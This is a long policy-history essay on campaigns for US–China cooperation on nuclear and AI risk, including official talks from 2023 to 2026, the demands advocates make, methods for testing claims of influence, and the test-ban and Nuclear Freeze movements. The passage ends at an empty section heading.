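# Advocacy for US–China cooperation on AI and nuclear risk: its methods and its effects

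## The official record, the demands and how influence is judged

Since the 1950s, scientists, citizens' groups and legislators have pressed governments to work with their rivals on shared dangers. Campaigners today want the United States and China to cooperate on the risks from nuclear weapons and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some publish signed open letters to governments, companies or the world. Others bring American and Chinese experts together in private, run mass campaigns, or work through Congress, whose members can write to the executive branch. These congressional letters have no legal force but may carry political weight.

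An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A large nuclear war might cause either, though researchers disagree on how likely that is. With AI, the main worry is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. People with this worry look beyond frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, to superintelligence, which would be far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. (In 2026 the Trump administration adopted "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general, so the phrase may have this broader meaning in official American texts.) Much of what diplomats discuss is less severe, such as an AI-assisted attack on banks, which could ruin many people without threatening humanity's survival. A government can agree to discuss such an attack without accepting that extinction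 is a real possibility.

Advocates focus on the United States and China partly because of their nuclear weapons and AI capabilities. Along with Russia, they hold the world's three largest nuclear arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and China's Foreign Ministry, as quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), calls them "two leading AI powers". Advocates also argue that neither country can protect itself alone. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, points out that criminals or terrorists can misuse a model anywhere, whichever country built it. Economic ties spread the damage further. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make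 Shared AI Risks a Priority*, cite the scholars S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang, who compare the global effects of a cyberattack on Chinese manufacturing to those of the COVID pandemic.

A two-country frame fits nuclear risk less well than AI, because Russia's arsenal is much larger than China's. Kuramitsu (2023), in *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*, put Russia's stockpile at 4,500 warheads and America's at roughly 3,800. China had over 600 by early 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The case for talking to Beijing therefore rests more on the growth of China's arsenal than on its size. In 2023 the Pentagon expected it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030.

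Diplomats classify contacts between rival countries by who takes part. Official talks, or Track I, are negotiations or exchanges between governments. A Track II dialogue brings together experts from the two countries unofficially, and it becomes Track 1.5 when officials attend in a private capacity. Participants in a Track II meeting cannot commit their governments, so they can try out ideas that would seem like concessions if an official raised them. Officials who attend a Track 1.5 meeting can take such ideas directly back to their ministries. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Everything in the official record below is Track I, and outsiders know it mostly through readouts, the meeting summaries that each government publishes.

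### Nuclear talks, 2023 to 2024

On 6 November 2023 Mallory Stewart, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, met Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, in Washington. Kuramitsu dates the previous such meeting to 2018, but Wang's *US and China hold nuclear arms control talks*, in the *South China Morning Post*, dates it to July 2019. The American side asked for more openness about China's nuclear forces and for practical measures to reduce risks, including in outer space. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023) has a different emphasis. It lists the Non-Proliferation Treaty, export control and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons among the topics, and calls for dialogue "on the basis of mutual respect". The meeting produced no specific result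 and no date for another. Kuramitsu reports that a senior US official told Reuters the next day that the Americans had learned nothing new about China's nuclear force.

Nine days after the talks, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) lists arms control and non-proliferation among the fields for further "working-level consultations". No further round took place. By 1 May 2024 the State Department was complaining that Beijing had declined a follow-on meeting and had not replied substantively to American suggestions, according to Hammer's Semafor report, *China declines to meet with US on nuclear arms control* (2024).

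Beijing made the suspension public on 17 July 2024. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024* (2024), Lin said that China had decided to "hold off discussion" on a new round of talks because the United States continued to sell arms to Taiwan, and that Washington was fully responsible. He said China was still open to communication if the United States respected its "core interests". The State Department replied that tying the talks to Taiwan "undermines strategic stability".

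The dates complicate Lin's explanation a little. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang 2024) lists American approvals of $300 million in December 2023 and $75 million in February 2024, an appropriation of $2 billion in military financing in April, and two more packages in June, worth $300 million and $360 million. The June packages came after China had refused. The earlier measures may have influenced the decision, but so may Beijing's older reluctance to discuss its arsenal while it is much smaller than the American one.

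As of December 2026, the United States and China had not met on nuclear arms control since that November 2023 meeting, apart from quiet conversations about American claims that China had resumed nuclear testing. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reported that this left the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in over half a century. In December 2026 an advocacy group's editorial, the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), said there were no negotiations on a successor, with or without China, although the American, Chinese and Russian presidents had promised a dialogue on nuclear risk that November.

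### AI talks and the Lima statement

Official talks on AI also go back to Woodside. According to the American statement, the leaders affirmed the need to "improve AI safety through U.S.-China government talks". The Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that the Chinese statement was vaguer on the subject.

The talks were held only once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who heads the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, according to a translation of the Chinese readout by Geopolitechs, a newsletter. The two sides' accounts have little in common except the point that AI carries both opportunities and risks. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the Americans raised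 the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", and wanted to keep lines of communication open. According to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the Chinese side wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and protested against American restrictions on China's AI sector.

Singer attributes the failure to a mismatch: Washington sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while Beijing sent foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. The delegation lists only partly support this, since China's also included its science, industry and internet regulators. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, agree with Singer and add that the meeting focused on military uses of AI. That claim is doubtful because neither government's account mentions military AI, neither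 delegation list includes a defence ministry, and Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported a belief that the talks had not covered nuclear decision-making at all.

Six months later, Biden and Xi addressed AI and nuclear weapons together at their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese text, which the newsletter Pekingnology printed beside the American one in *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, has almost the same words, with "stressed" for "affirmed". In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), national security adviser Jake Sullivan called it the first such statement by the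 two countries.

The agreed sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the AI that might sort radar warnings or propose targets before anyone decides. It does not define "human control" or provide for any checks. The American readout also includes a call for prudence in military AI generally, which is absent from the Chinese one.

### What advocates ask for

Their demands range from regular meetings between officials to a treaty with inspectors. The table lists them roughly in order of how much each would bind a government.

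| Demand | What the two governments would do | What each could check about the other |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | Meet on a schedule to exchange views and technical practice | Whether the right people turn up |
| Incident channel | Keep a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents | Whether the line works, but not whether the other side uses it honestly |
| Human-control commitment | Pledge that people, not AI, will decide on the use of nuclear weapons or on other military action | Very little, since command systems are secret |
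| Shared testing standards | Agree how developers should test frontier AI for dangerous abilities | Published results, but not tests of secret models |
| Agreed prohibitions | Rule out named uses of AI, such as certain cyberattacks | Some breaches, usually after the harm |
| Mutual pause | Stop developing the most capable AI systems for a time | Large training runs, given some way of monitoring data centres |
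| Verified treaty | Accept binding limits, with agreed ways of checking them | Whatever the inspectors can reach |

Governments don't have to take these steps in this order. In 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, although their governments had no incident channel and no regular talks on AI.

Specialists mostly disagree about how far cooperation should go. In a July 2026 commentary published by Brookings, MacCarthy and Schonander call for technical experts to compare notes on a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures that could wreck critical infrastructure. Neither country would give anything up in return for what the other does. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which each country adopts safety measures because it considers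 them worthwhile. In May 2026 they had endorsed a slightly longer list from Kyle Chan of Brookings, which included official channels, non-binding guidelines and some sharing of information about incidents.

Singer puts shared testing methods first. The two sides could discuss how to organise "red teams", groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave, while keeping private the prompts that extract sensitive data and any specialist knowledge of biology. He rejects trading advanced chips for Chinese safety promises. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, goes further and proposes a crisis mechanism with red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations, model theft and autonomous military escalation. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants agreements that would put some limits on China's AI development and modest ones on America's.

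MacCarthy and Schonander answer Triolo and McGuire that red lines can come only after a gradual process has restored some trust. The dispute is over whether trust has to come first. Verification, or checking that the other side keeps an agreement, is meant to let rivals make bargains without trusting each other. The standard model is New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, all of which inspectors can count, and allowed on-site inspections. But inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. AI models are harder to count than missiles because anyone who has a copy can make another.

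Nuclear campaigners also make their demands in stages. In the December editorial, the Arms Control Association asks the five recognised nuclear powers to freeze the size of their forces as a step towards verifiable cuts. This freeze is similar to the mutual pause.

### Testing a claim of influence

When a government does something campaigners asked for, the campaigners tend to claim some of the credit. Process tracing tests a causal claim like this about a single case by checking documents, testimony, the order of events and rival explanations. For advocacy, that means answering four questions.

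Pressure can only have influenced a decision if it came first. That timing is weak evidence of influence, though, because some letter precedes almost every announcement about AI. The relevant date is when the decision was made, which may be months before it was published.

One test of influence is whether the decision matches the demand. A general call for dialogue matches nearly any summit, so that match is weak evidence. It is much stronger evidence if an unusual phrase or a particular design from the campaign later appears in an official text, provided the campaigners did not get it from officials.

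One test of influence is whether documents or insiders credit the advocacy. Drafts, minutes and memoirs are the best sources. None of the official readouts from Woodside, Geneva or Lima mentions an outside group, but readouts seldom do, so the omission is only weak evidence against influence. Testimony also needs discounting, because campaigners may overstate their influence to satisfy donors, and officials may understate it to claim ideas as their own.

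The hardest question, and the one campaigners most often skip, is whether the decision would have been made without their advocacy. Answering it fully requires identifying the other influences on the decision and judging whether they would have been enough on their own.

A hypothetical example shows how the first two tests can mislead. On 3 March, sixty scientists publish an open letter asking Washington and Beijing for an incident channel, and on 10 March the two governments announce one. The letter came first, and the announcement matches its request exactly. But minutes released two years later show that negotiators had settled the text on 12 February and fixed the announcement date at the same meeting. One of the letter's drafters had heard about the plan from a friend in the delegation, and this prompted the letter. The governments would have announced the channel on 10 March without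 it. If the minutes had instead shown a draft without a channel on 1 March and a draft with one on 6 March, beside a note citing the scientists, they would have supported the opposite conclusion, even though the dates of the letter and the announcement were the same.

Real cases are rarely this clear, but in a few, timing alone rules out influence on an event. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), a group of former officials and experts, gathered over 85 signatures for a statement supporting the US–China nuclear talks of November 2023. It published the statement after both the talks and the Woodside summit, so the statement could not have caused either. At most, it could have helped bring about a second round of talks, which China refused.

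A second case from the same month passes the timing test, but that proves little. The Arms Control Association (2023) told its supporters that the talks followed a proposal Sullivan had outlined at the association's annual meeting. He had spoken there on 2 June, five months earlier. But the proposal was the administration's, and Biden had long called for such talks, so on this evidence the association's part was to provide the platform.

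MacCarthy and Schonander make a stronger claim for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which they believe helped lay the groundwork for the Geneva meeting. The timing is consistent with this, since the dialogue began in 2019. But the White House traces the meeting to the agreement at Woodside, so crediting the experts would require evidence that they influenced that agreement. The experts had been discussing military AI, so the topics also match poorly if the Geneva meeting did not cover it.

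The fourth question is the difficult one for the Lima statement. Washington had pressed Beijing for months to return to nuclear talks, according to Asia Financial, so it had its own reasons to want a nuclear sentence in the record before Biden left office. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government already thought it wise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, and that the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Neither government's readout gives a motive, so this is their interpretation. If they are right, the private expert talks that some participants credit for the statement could have affected its wording and timing, but neither government had to change its policy to make it.

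## Mass campaigns against nuclear weapons and their effect on diplomacy

Mass campaigns are better documented than private expert talks. Since the Cold War, archives have opened and retired officials have given interviews, so historians can compare what campaigners claimed with what governments recorded at the time. They have studied two American campaigns especially closely: the one against nuclear testing, which preceded a 1963 treaty, and the Nuclear Freeze of the early 1980s. Both concerned the Soviet Union, so anyone who offers them as models for dealing with China has to show that the same methods could work with China.

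### How protest is supposed to reach negotiators

A president who refuses to negotiate with a rival normally loses few votes over it, because few people vote on nuclear weapons. A mass campaign tries to get more people to vote against a president who refuses. It also gives sympathetic members of Congress a popular cause, and they can withhold money for new weapons until the president agrees to talk. Officials who already want an agreement can point to the protests when they argue with colleagues who don't.

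*Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf (2018), also describes ways to influence policy without mass protest. Campaigners may give officials information or ideas that they find persuasive, or change moral attitudes to a weapon. Some Cold War groups also built relationships with important people in the Soviet Union.

Large movements on nuclear weapons are rare. David Meyer, in *How to Save the World* (2024), an essay on what activists can learn from past nuclear campaigns, argues that they depend less on tactics than on splits among experts. When specialists keep losing arguments inside the government, they turn to the public, and small groups that were already campaigning find an audience. The movement fades once the government seems to be dealing with the problem. A president can therefore quieten a campaign by opening talks, without meeting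 its demands. In Meyer's view, American leaders have long used arms control to manage opposition at home as well as the arms race.

### The test-ban campaign, 1957 to 1963

By the late 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were testing hydrogen bombs in the open air, and winds spread radioactive fallout around the world. People feared that it would build up in the environment and cause genetic damage, according to the State Historical Society of Iowa's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The historian Paul Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, writes of a "full-blown fallout scare". From 1958 researchers in St Louis collected children's milk teeth and found rising amounts of strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests that the body stores in bone as it does calcium.

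Norman Cousins, editor of the *Saturday Review*, helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) in November 1957 and served as co-chairman. SANE's early-1960s pamphlet *A Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Now* lists Albert Schweitzer, Bertrand Russell and the cellist Pablo Casals among the honorary sponsors. In November 1961 a newer group, Women Strike for Peace, held protests in dozens of American cities. Many of the women who took part were mothers worried about radioactive milk. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* lists similar movements in Britain, Japan, West Germany and elsewhere, so the US government faced pressure from its allies' citizens as well as its own.

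President Eisenhower was willing to discuss arms control but preferred his own proposals, such as "Atoms for Peace", a plan to share civilian nuclear technology. Knopf finds that American and foreign protest together persuaded the administration to make ending nuclear tests a priority. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned Eisenhower that the "slight military gains" from further testing would be "outweighed by the political losses", according to an article on ZNetwork. In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing and began negotiations, but they had reached no agreement when testing resumed in 1961.

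In November 1962, a month after the Cuban missile crisis, Cousins asked President Kennedy at the White House whether he should see the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about a test ban. Kennedy said yes, according to PeaceVoice's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World*. Early in 1963 the negotiations stalled over how many inspections each side could make on the other's territory. According to the Arms Control Association's *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*, Khrushchev believed that Kennedy would accept two to four a year, and had persuaded his colleagues to allow two or three. When Kennedy asked for more, Khrushchev felt betrayed. On 12 March Kennedy spent 80 minutes with Cousins and urged him to go back to Moscow.

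Pietrobon (2016), who used secret White House recordings to study these visits, concludes that Cousins played a small part in moving the treaty forward. His position at SANE may have recommended him to both leaders, but he helped as a trusted individual carrying messages for the president, not by putting public pressure on him.

In a speech on 10 June 1963, President Kennedy called for a new approach to peace with the Soviet Union. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, where the governments had been unable to agree on inspections.

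Kennedy still needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty. On 7 August he met the organisers of a Citizens Committee, which Cousins coordinated, and promised them his full support for a publicity campaign. Common Dreams (2013) reports that 80 per cent of the public opposed the treaty that month, but this figure is doubtful. *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963) appeared on 8 July, and the Democratic National Committee reprinted it. Support would have had to collapse within weeks for both figures to be right. The committee probably organised existing support rather than reversing public opposition. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, with most Republicans in favour, according to the Council for Livable World's *Nuclear Test Ban Anniversary* (2009).

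The best evidence of how much the campaign contributed is Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of 65 declassified documents published in 2003 by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. World opinion played a central part in White House support for a ban under both presidents. But senior officials also favored a ban because they believed that the United States was ahead in weapons technology and that it would preserve this lead by stopping tests. They hoped, too, to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, which had been a motive from the beginning, according to the National Security Archive's *The Test Ban Challenge*.

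Protest explains why the governments negotiated over testing better than it explains why they reached a deal in 1963. Without the fallout scare, Eisenhower might well have put another measure at the top of the agenda. But five years of campaigning had not produced a treaty. By the summer of 1963, Kennedy and Khrushchev had been through the missile crisis and were ready to leave underground tests out of the ban, although the campaigners wanted all testing to stop. Knopf also found in his other Cold War cases that protest could put a subject on the agenda and help win ratification, but had little influence on the terms once serious bargaining began.

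The compromise had mixed effects. Burr and Montford call the end of atmospheric testing by the superpowers a possible "global public health success", citing a government study that linked the fallout to cancer deaths. But the National Security Archive points out that the treaty also made underground testing routine, and Meyer notes that the number of tests rose after 1963. Most of the public lost interest once the fallout was gone from the air.

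### The Nuclear Freeze, 1980 to 1984

In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, told a meeting of American peace groups to change their demand. Several of them wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons on its own. She said most Americans would agree if the groups asked both superpowers to stop together. Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published in April 1980, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The two arsenals were roughly equal, so a freeze would not put either side at a disadvantage.

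*The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, a history by Lawrence Wittner based partly on interviews with both sides, traces how support for a nuclear freeze spread. In November 1980, 59 of the 62 western Massachusetts towns that voted on a freeze approved it. The campaign set up its headquarters in St Louis, away from the east-coast peace groups, to look respectable to middle America. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed a freeze. On 12 June, nearly a million people rallied in New York, the largest political demonstration in American history up to then, and the campaign delivered petitions with 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions at the United Nations.

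That autumn ten states voted on the Freeze, and it passed in nine. These ballots, with others in cities and counties, covered about a third of the American electorate. None had legal force over foreign policy. Even in California, Reagan's home state, the Freeze won by 52 to 48 per cent, though the same voters elected a Republican senator who had opposed it. Polls in 1983 found average support of 72 per cent, but not all supporters followed the issue closely. In a March 1982 poll, 60 per cent favoured a freeze and 43 per cent had not heard of the campaign.

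Ronald Reagan's administration, which was planning a large nuclear build-up, took the movement seriously. Robert McFarlane, later national security adviser, told Wittner that he chaired a group to fight it, with members from the CIA, the Pentagon, the State Department and other agencies. In Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, McFarlane recalls ordering the members and their deputies to make at least four public appearances each within thirty days. Reagan claimed in November 1982 that "foreign agents" had helped start the campaign, but the FBI found no evidence that Moscow directed it.

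In *A Force to be Reckoned With*, Henry Maar describes a more conciliatory strategy that he found in Reagan Library files. On 16 April 1982, the aide Red Cavaney advised the White House not to mock supporters of a nuclear freeze, but to answer them through the media. Another aide, James Cicconi, argued that the administration would have to adopt "freeze language" to win over any significant part of the movement.

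On 17 April Reagan said on the radio that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and told protesters that he was with them. He had already told a press conference on 31 March that nobody could win a nuclear war. Cavaney's memo came after the press conference, so it could have influenced only the radio speech. The movement could have influenced both statements, because it had reached Congress earlier in March, when Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield announced their freeze resolution.

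The movement had both its clearest successes and its clearest disappointment in Congress. In December 1982 Congress refused money for immediate production of the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited the Freeze with this vote and wrote that no modern president had previously lost a vote on a major weapon. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but its supporters had weakened it by then. The resolution was not binding, and it left the US and Soviet governments to decide "when and how" to freeze. A week later Congress approved money for the MX, and in November the Senate rejected the resolution. Maar concludes that many politicians liked the popularity of the Freeze more than its content.

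The movement was losing momentum by the end of 1983. In March Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield, which let him promise safety from nuclear war without a freeze. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and trust in Moscow fell further. The Democrats adopted the Freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan won easily. In 1987 the Freeze campaign merged with SANE. The merged organisation, now called Peace Action, says it has over 100,000 members.

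### Why Reagan negotiated

The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a freeze. But in December 1987, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of missiles, and their governments later cut their long-range arsenals. Historians disagree about how much credit the protesters deserve for this.

*The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, an extract from Wittner's history of the worldwide movement, makes the boldest claim, attributing modern nuclear arms control "primarily" to the citizens' campaign. Wittner's best evidence is testimony about American policy. In the autumn of 1983 Reagan told George Shultz, his secretary of state, that if things got "hotter and hotter" and arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Richard Wirthlin, who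 drafted the plan for Reagan's re-election, said that public fear of nuclear war was "a huge vulnerability". After the election, Shultz warned Reagan that Congress would not pay for important weapons without meaningful negotiations.

Reagan asked for 200 MX missiles, and Congress funded 50. McFarlane told Wittner that the government needed political support to obtain its appropriations, and that this required "an arms control policy worthy of the name". The steps from protest to policy are fairly clear in this case. Voters worried, members of Congress held back money, and the White House moved to open strategic arms talks in May 1982 and later softened its positions.

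Knopf reaches a narrower conclusion by different means. In a statistical study, *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998), he found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks during the Cold War, even after allowing for other influences. According to his case study of the Freeze, Reagan's officials meant to finish modernising the arsenal before negotiating with Moscow, but the movement made them start talks earlier. It also hurried them into drawing up their own proposals, though they did not adopt the Freeze.

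Meyer puts little trust in officials' recollections because officials tend to play down outside influence. He looks instead for changes in weapons, budgets, doctrine and rhetoric that are hard to explain without a movement. By that standard, he credits the Freeze with modest gains, such as fewer MX missiles than planned and Reagan's public rejection of nuclear war. Officials' reluctance to share credit makes their admissions of pressure more telling. But McFarlane's "huge effort" against the Freeze shows only that he feared it, since a government can fear a movement and defeat it without changing its policies.

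The INF Treaty grew out of an American offer that echoed a protest slogan but may not have been meant to succeed. NATO planned to put new American cruise and Pershing missiles in western Europe to counter Soviet SS-20s, and millions of Europeans protested. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the missiles if Moscow scrapped its SS-20s. That evening Richard Burt, a State Department official, told the British activist Mary Kaldor that the idea came from her movement's banners, which read "No cruise, no Pershing, no SS-20." Yet several officials later said that colleagues had designed this "zero option" for Moscow to reject, so that the missiles could go in. Stan Riveles, a retired American negotiator, called it a ploy to win over the public, according to *Confronting the Bomb*, the Wilson Center's summary of a discussion of Wittner's work. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983,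 when the first missiles arrived. Four years later Gorbachev accepted the offer, and Washington could hardly withdraw it.

Some conservatives draw the opposite lesson. "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd," George H. W. Bush said in 1992, and credited "peace through strength". The treaty gives them a good argument, which Wittner doesn't fully answer. By 1987 the United States had missiles in Europe to trade for the Soviet SS-20s because protesters had failed to stop the American deployment. Wittner replies that Gorbachev and two senior Soviet officials denied that American military strength had intimidated them. He also cites Shultz, who said that the difficulty of deploying land-based missiles was a reason to press for strategic talks. This reply is stronger for long-range weapons, of which Congress had given Reagan fewer than he wanted, than for the missiles in Europe.

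Other historians point to crises. The downing of the Korean airliner could have frightened Reagan into a softer line, as could a NATO exercise in November 1983 that some Soviet officials may have taken for preparations for an attack. *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear strike on Kansas, could have had the same effect. Reagan wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". These events may help to explain his conciliatory speech of January 1984, but they came too late to explain what he said in the spring of 1982.

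Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons is a stronger rival explanation, because it helps account for what he did after the movement had shrunk. In 1986 he discussed abolishing nuclear weapons with Gorbachev at Reykjavik, which alarmed his advisers. Maar answers that Reagan had left policy in 1981 to people who detested arms control, and that his private views had little effect until political conditions allowed him to act on them. Knopf suggests that the two explanations are compatible, because the Freeze may have drawn out a hostility to nuclear weapons that Reagan already felt.

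Without Gorbachev, though, this pressure on Washington might have produced only more talks. Wittner treats him as a convert to the movement, since he met its leaders often and said publicly that his "new thinking" had absorbed their demands. But Gorbachev was seeking friends in the West, which gave him a reason to say so. The notes of a Politburo meeting in February 1987 are better evidence, because he had no Western audience there. He told his colleagues that separating the European missiles from other disputes would be "our response to the state of public opinion around the world". He also wanted to reduce the burden of military spending on a failing economy, and nobody can tell from one remark how much each reason mattered.

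David Patterson, a former editor of the State Department's documentary history, said at the same discussion as Riveles that the movement was one of several important influences, which is a fair estimate. Maar cites J. Michael Hogan and Christian Peterson, who doubt that it was effective, but the evidence that it affected Reagan's language, the timing of talks and the MX budget is strong enough to outweigh their doubts. The movement probably also helped bring about the treaties, but a different Soviet leader could have wasted any opportunity it created.

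### What carries over to China

China was the most important country that did not join the 1963 treaty. Beijing denounced it that July as a fraud. The treaty let the three nuclear powers keep their arsenals and go on testing underground, while a country still trying to build its first bomb would lose the easiest way to test one. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and continued atmospheric tests until 1980. American campaigners had wanted to limit the superpowers, but China believed the resulting treaty protected the superpowers' monopoly. China signed the comprehensive test ban of 1996 but, like the United States, did not ratify it.

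Beijing can make a similar complaint about a freeze today. Forsberg's proposal depended on two arsenals of about the same size. If the United States and China froze theirs at 2026 levels, Washington would keep several times as many warheads as Beijing. Chinese officials who regard their growing force as a way to catch up would give up much more than the Americans. A workable version would need different limits for each country or a promise of later American cuts, and neither is easy to put in a campaign slogan.

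China has no independent movement that can campaign against nuclear weapons. The Chinese People's Association for Peace and Disarmament, the country's best-known peace organisation, works closely with the Communist Party. It can host foreign campaigners and pass on their views, but it doesn't organise protests against China's own weapons. The Soviet case is only partly reassuring. Soviet citizens also had little freedom to protest in 1985, and Western campaigners still reached Gorbachev. But they did so through private meetings with a leader who wanted to hear them, and a rally in New York could not produce such a leader.

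A campaign also has to put pressure on the government that is refusing to talk. Reagan wanted to delay negotiations, so an American campaign could make delay politically damaging for him. In 2024, Beijing broke off the nuclear talks while Washington was asking for another round, so American protesters calling for talks would have been demanding something their government already wanted. They could still have pressed it to offer China more, perhaps by limiting missile defences or arms sales to Taiwan, but it would have been much harder to win public support for that.

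In a working paper for the Peace Research Center Prague, Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf found that 84 to 88 per cent of Americans support arms-control talks with Russia and China, with broad agreement across the parties. That is more support than the Freeze ever had, so public opinion is not the obstacle. They also found that people knew little about particular agreements. In 1982 organisers used a similar level of support to put the issue on ballots and threaten missile budgets, and no campaign on China has done anything comparable.

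Senate approval for arms control treaties has also become harder to win. Most Republican senators voted for the test ban in 1963. *Brakeman or booster?*, a comparison of 24 American decisions on arms control treaties from 1963 to 2021, finds that conservative opponents of treaties in the Senate, together with other factors, have helped cause the decline of arms control since the Cold War. A treaty with China would need votes from both parties, but Meyer warns that a movement that wins over one party may now provoke the other into opposing it.

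### Current campaigns that involve China

Campaigners for a United Nations ban on nuclear weapons chose a strategy that did not depend on the nuclear powers. They began with meetings at which diplomats heard what a nuclear war would do to people, then asked the states without nuclear weapons to outlaw them. According to Knopf, the campaigners reasoned that no nuclear-armed state was going to join, but that a treaty might strengthen the moral rule against these weapons over time. He also speculates that the meetings may have done more in the short run than the treaty, by making officials think about the consequences of nuclear war.

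The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, a coalition of several hundred groups, led the public campaign for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017. In July of that year 122 states voted for the treaty, which entered into force in January 2021. China briefly seemed less hostile to it than the other established nuclear powers. In 2016 China abstained in the UN vote on starting negotiations, while the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against. It then stayed away from the negotiations, and in 2018 it joined the other four in a statement that they would never sign the treaty. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, and so far it has had no visible effect on the Chinese or American arsenal.

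Campaigners for no first use, a promise not to use nuclear weapons unless an enemy uses them first, mainly target Washington. China has made the promise since its first nuclear test in 1964, and in 2024 it proposed that the five recognised nuclear powers make it to one another. In the United States, a coalition called Back from the Brink, which began in 2017, includes no first use among its demands. It has copied the Freeze in collecting resolutions from city councils and several state legislatures. The Biden administration studied the idea and rejected it in 2022 as too risky. American sceptics add that nobody can verify a promise about what a government would do in a war, and that China's new silos and warheads make its pledge harder to believe. Supporters reply that the pledge would at least remove one reason for either side to fire early in a crisis. China's policy matches the campaigners'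 demand but predates their campaign, which did not produce it.

In January 2022, the five powers, including China, jointly affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a phrase Reagan had used in 1982. If the Freeze movement pushed Reagan into saying it, the movement had a small, late influence on a text that China accepted. The statement does not commit any country to reducing its arsenal, and China's arsenal kept growing.

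The idea of bringing China into arms control had official backing from the start. In 2020 the first Trump administration invited Beijing to join its talks with Russia, and Beijing refused, citing the difference in the size of the arsenals. Some advocates suspected that Washington was using China's absence as an excuse to let New START expire. Since then, groups such as the Arms Control Association have also asked for steps that China might find easier, such as talks about risk. In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risk, which comes closest to what these groups want. No mass movement preceded that promise, so any influence advocates had on it came through less public channels.

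## Private talks between American and Chinese experts

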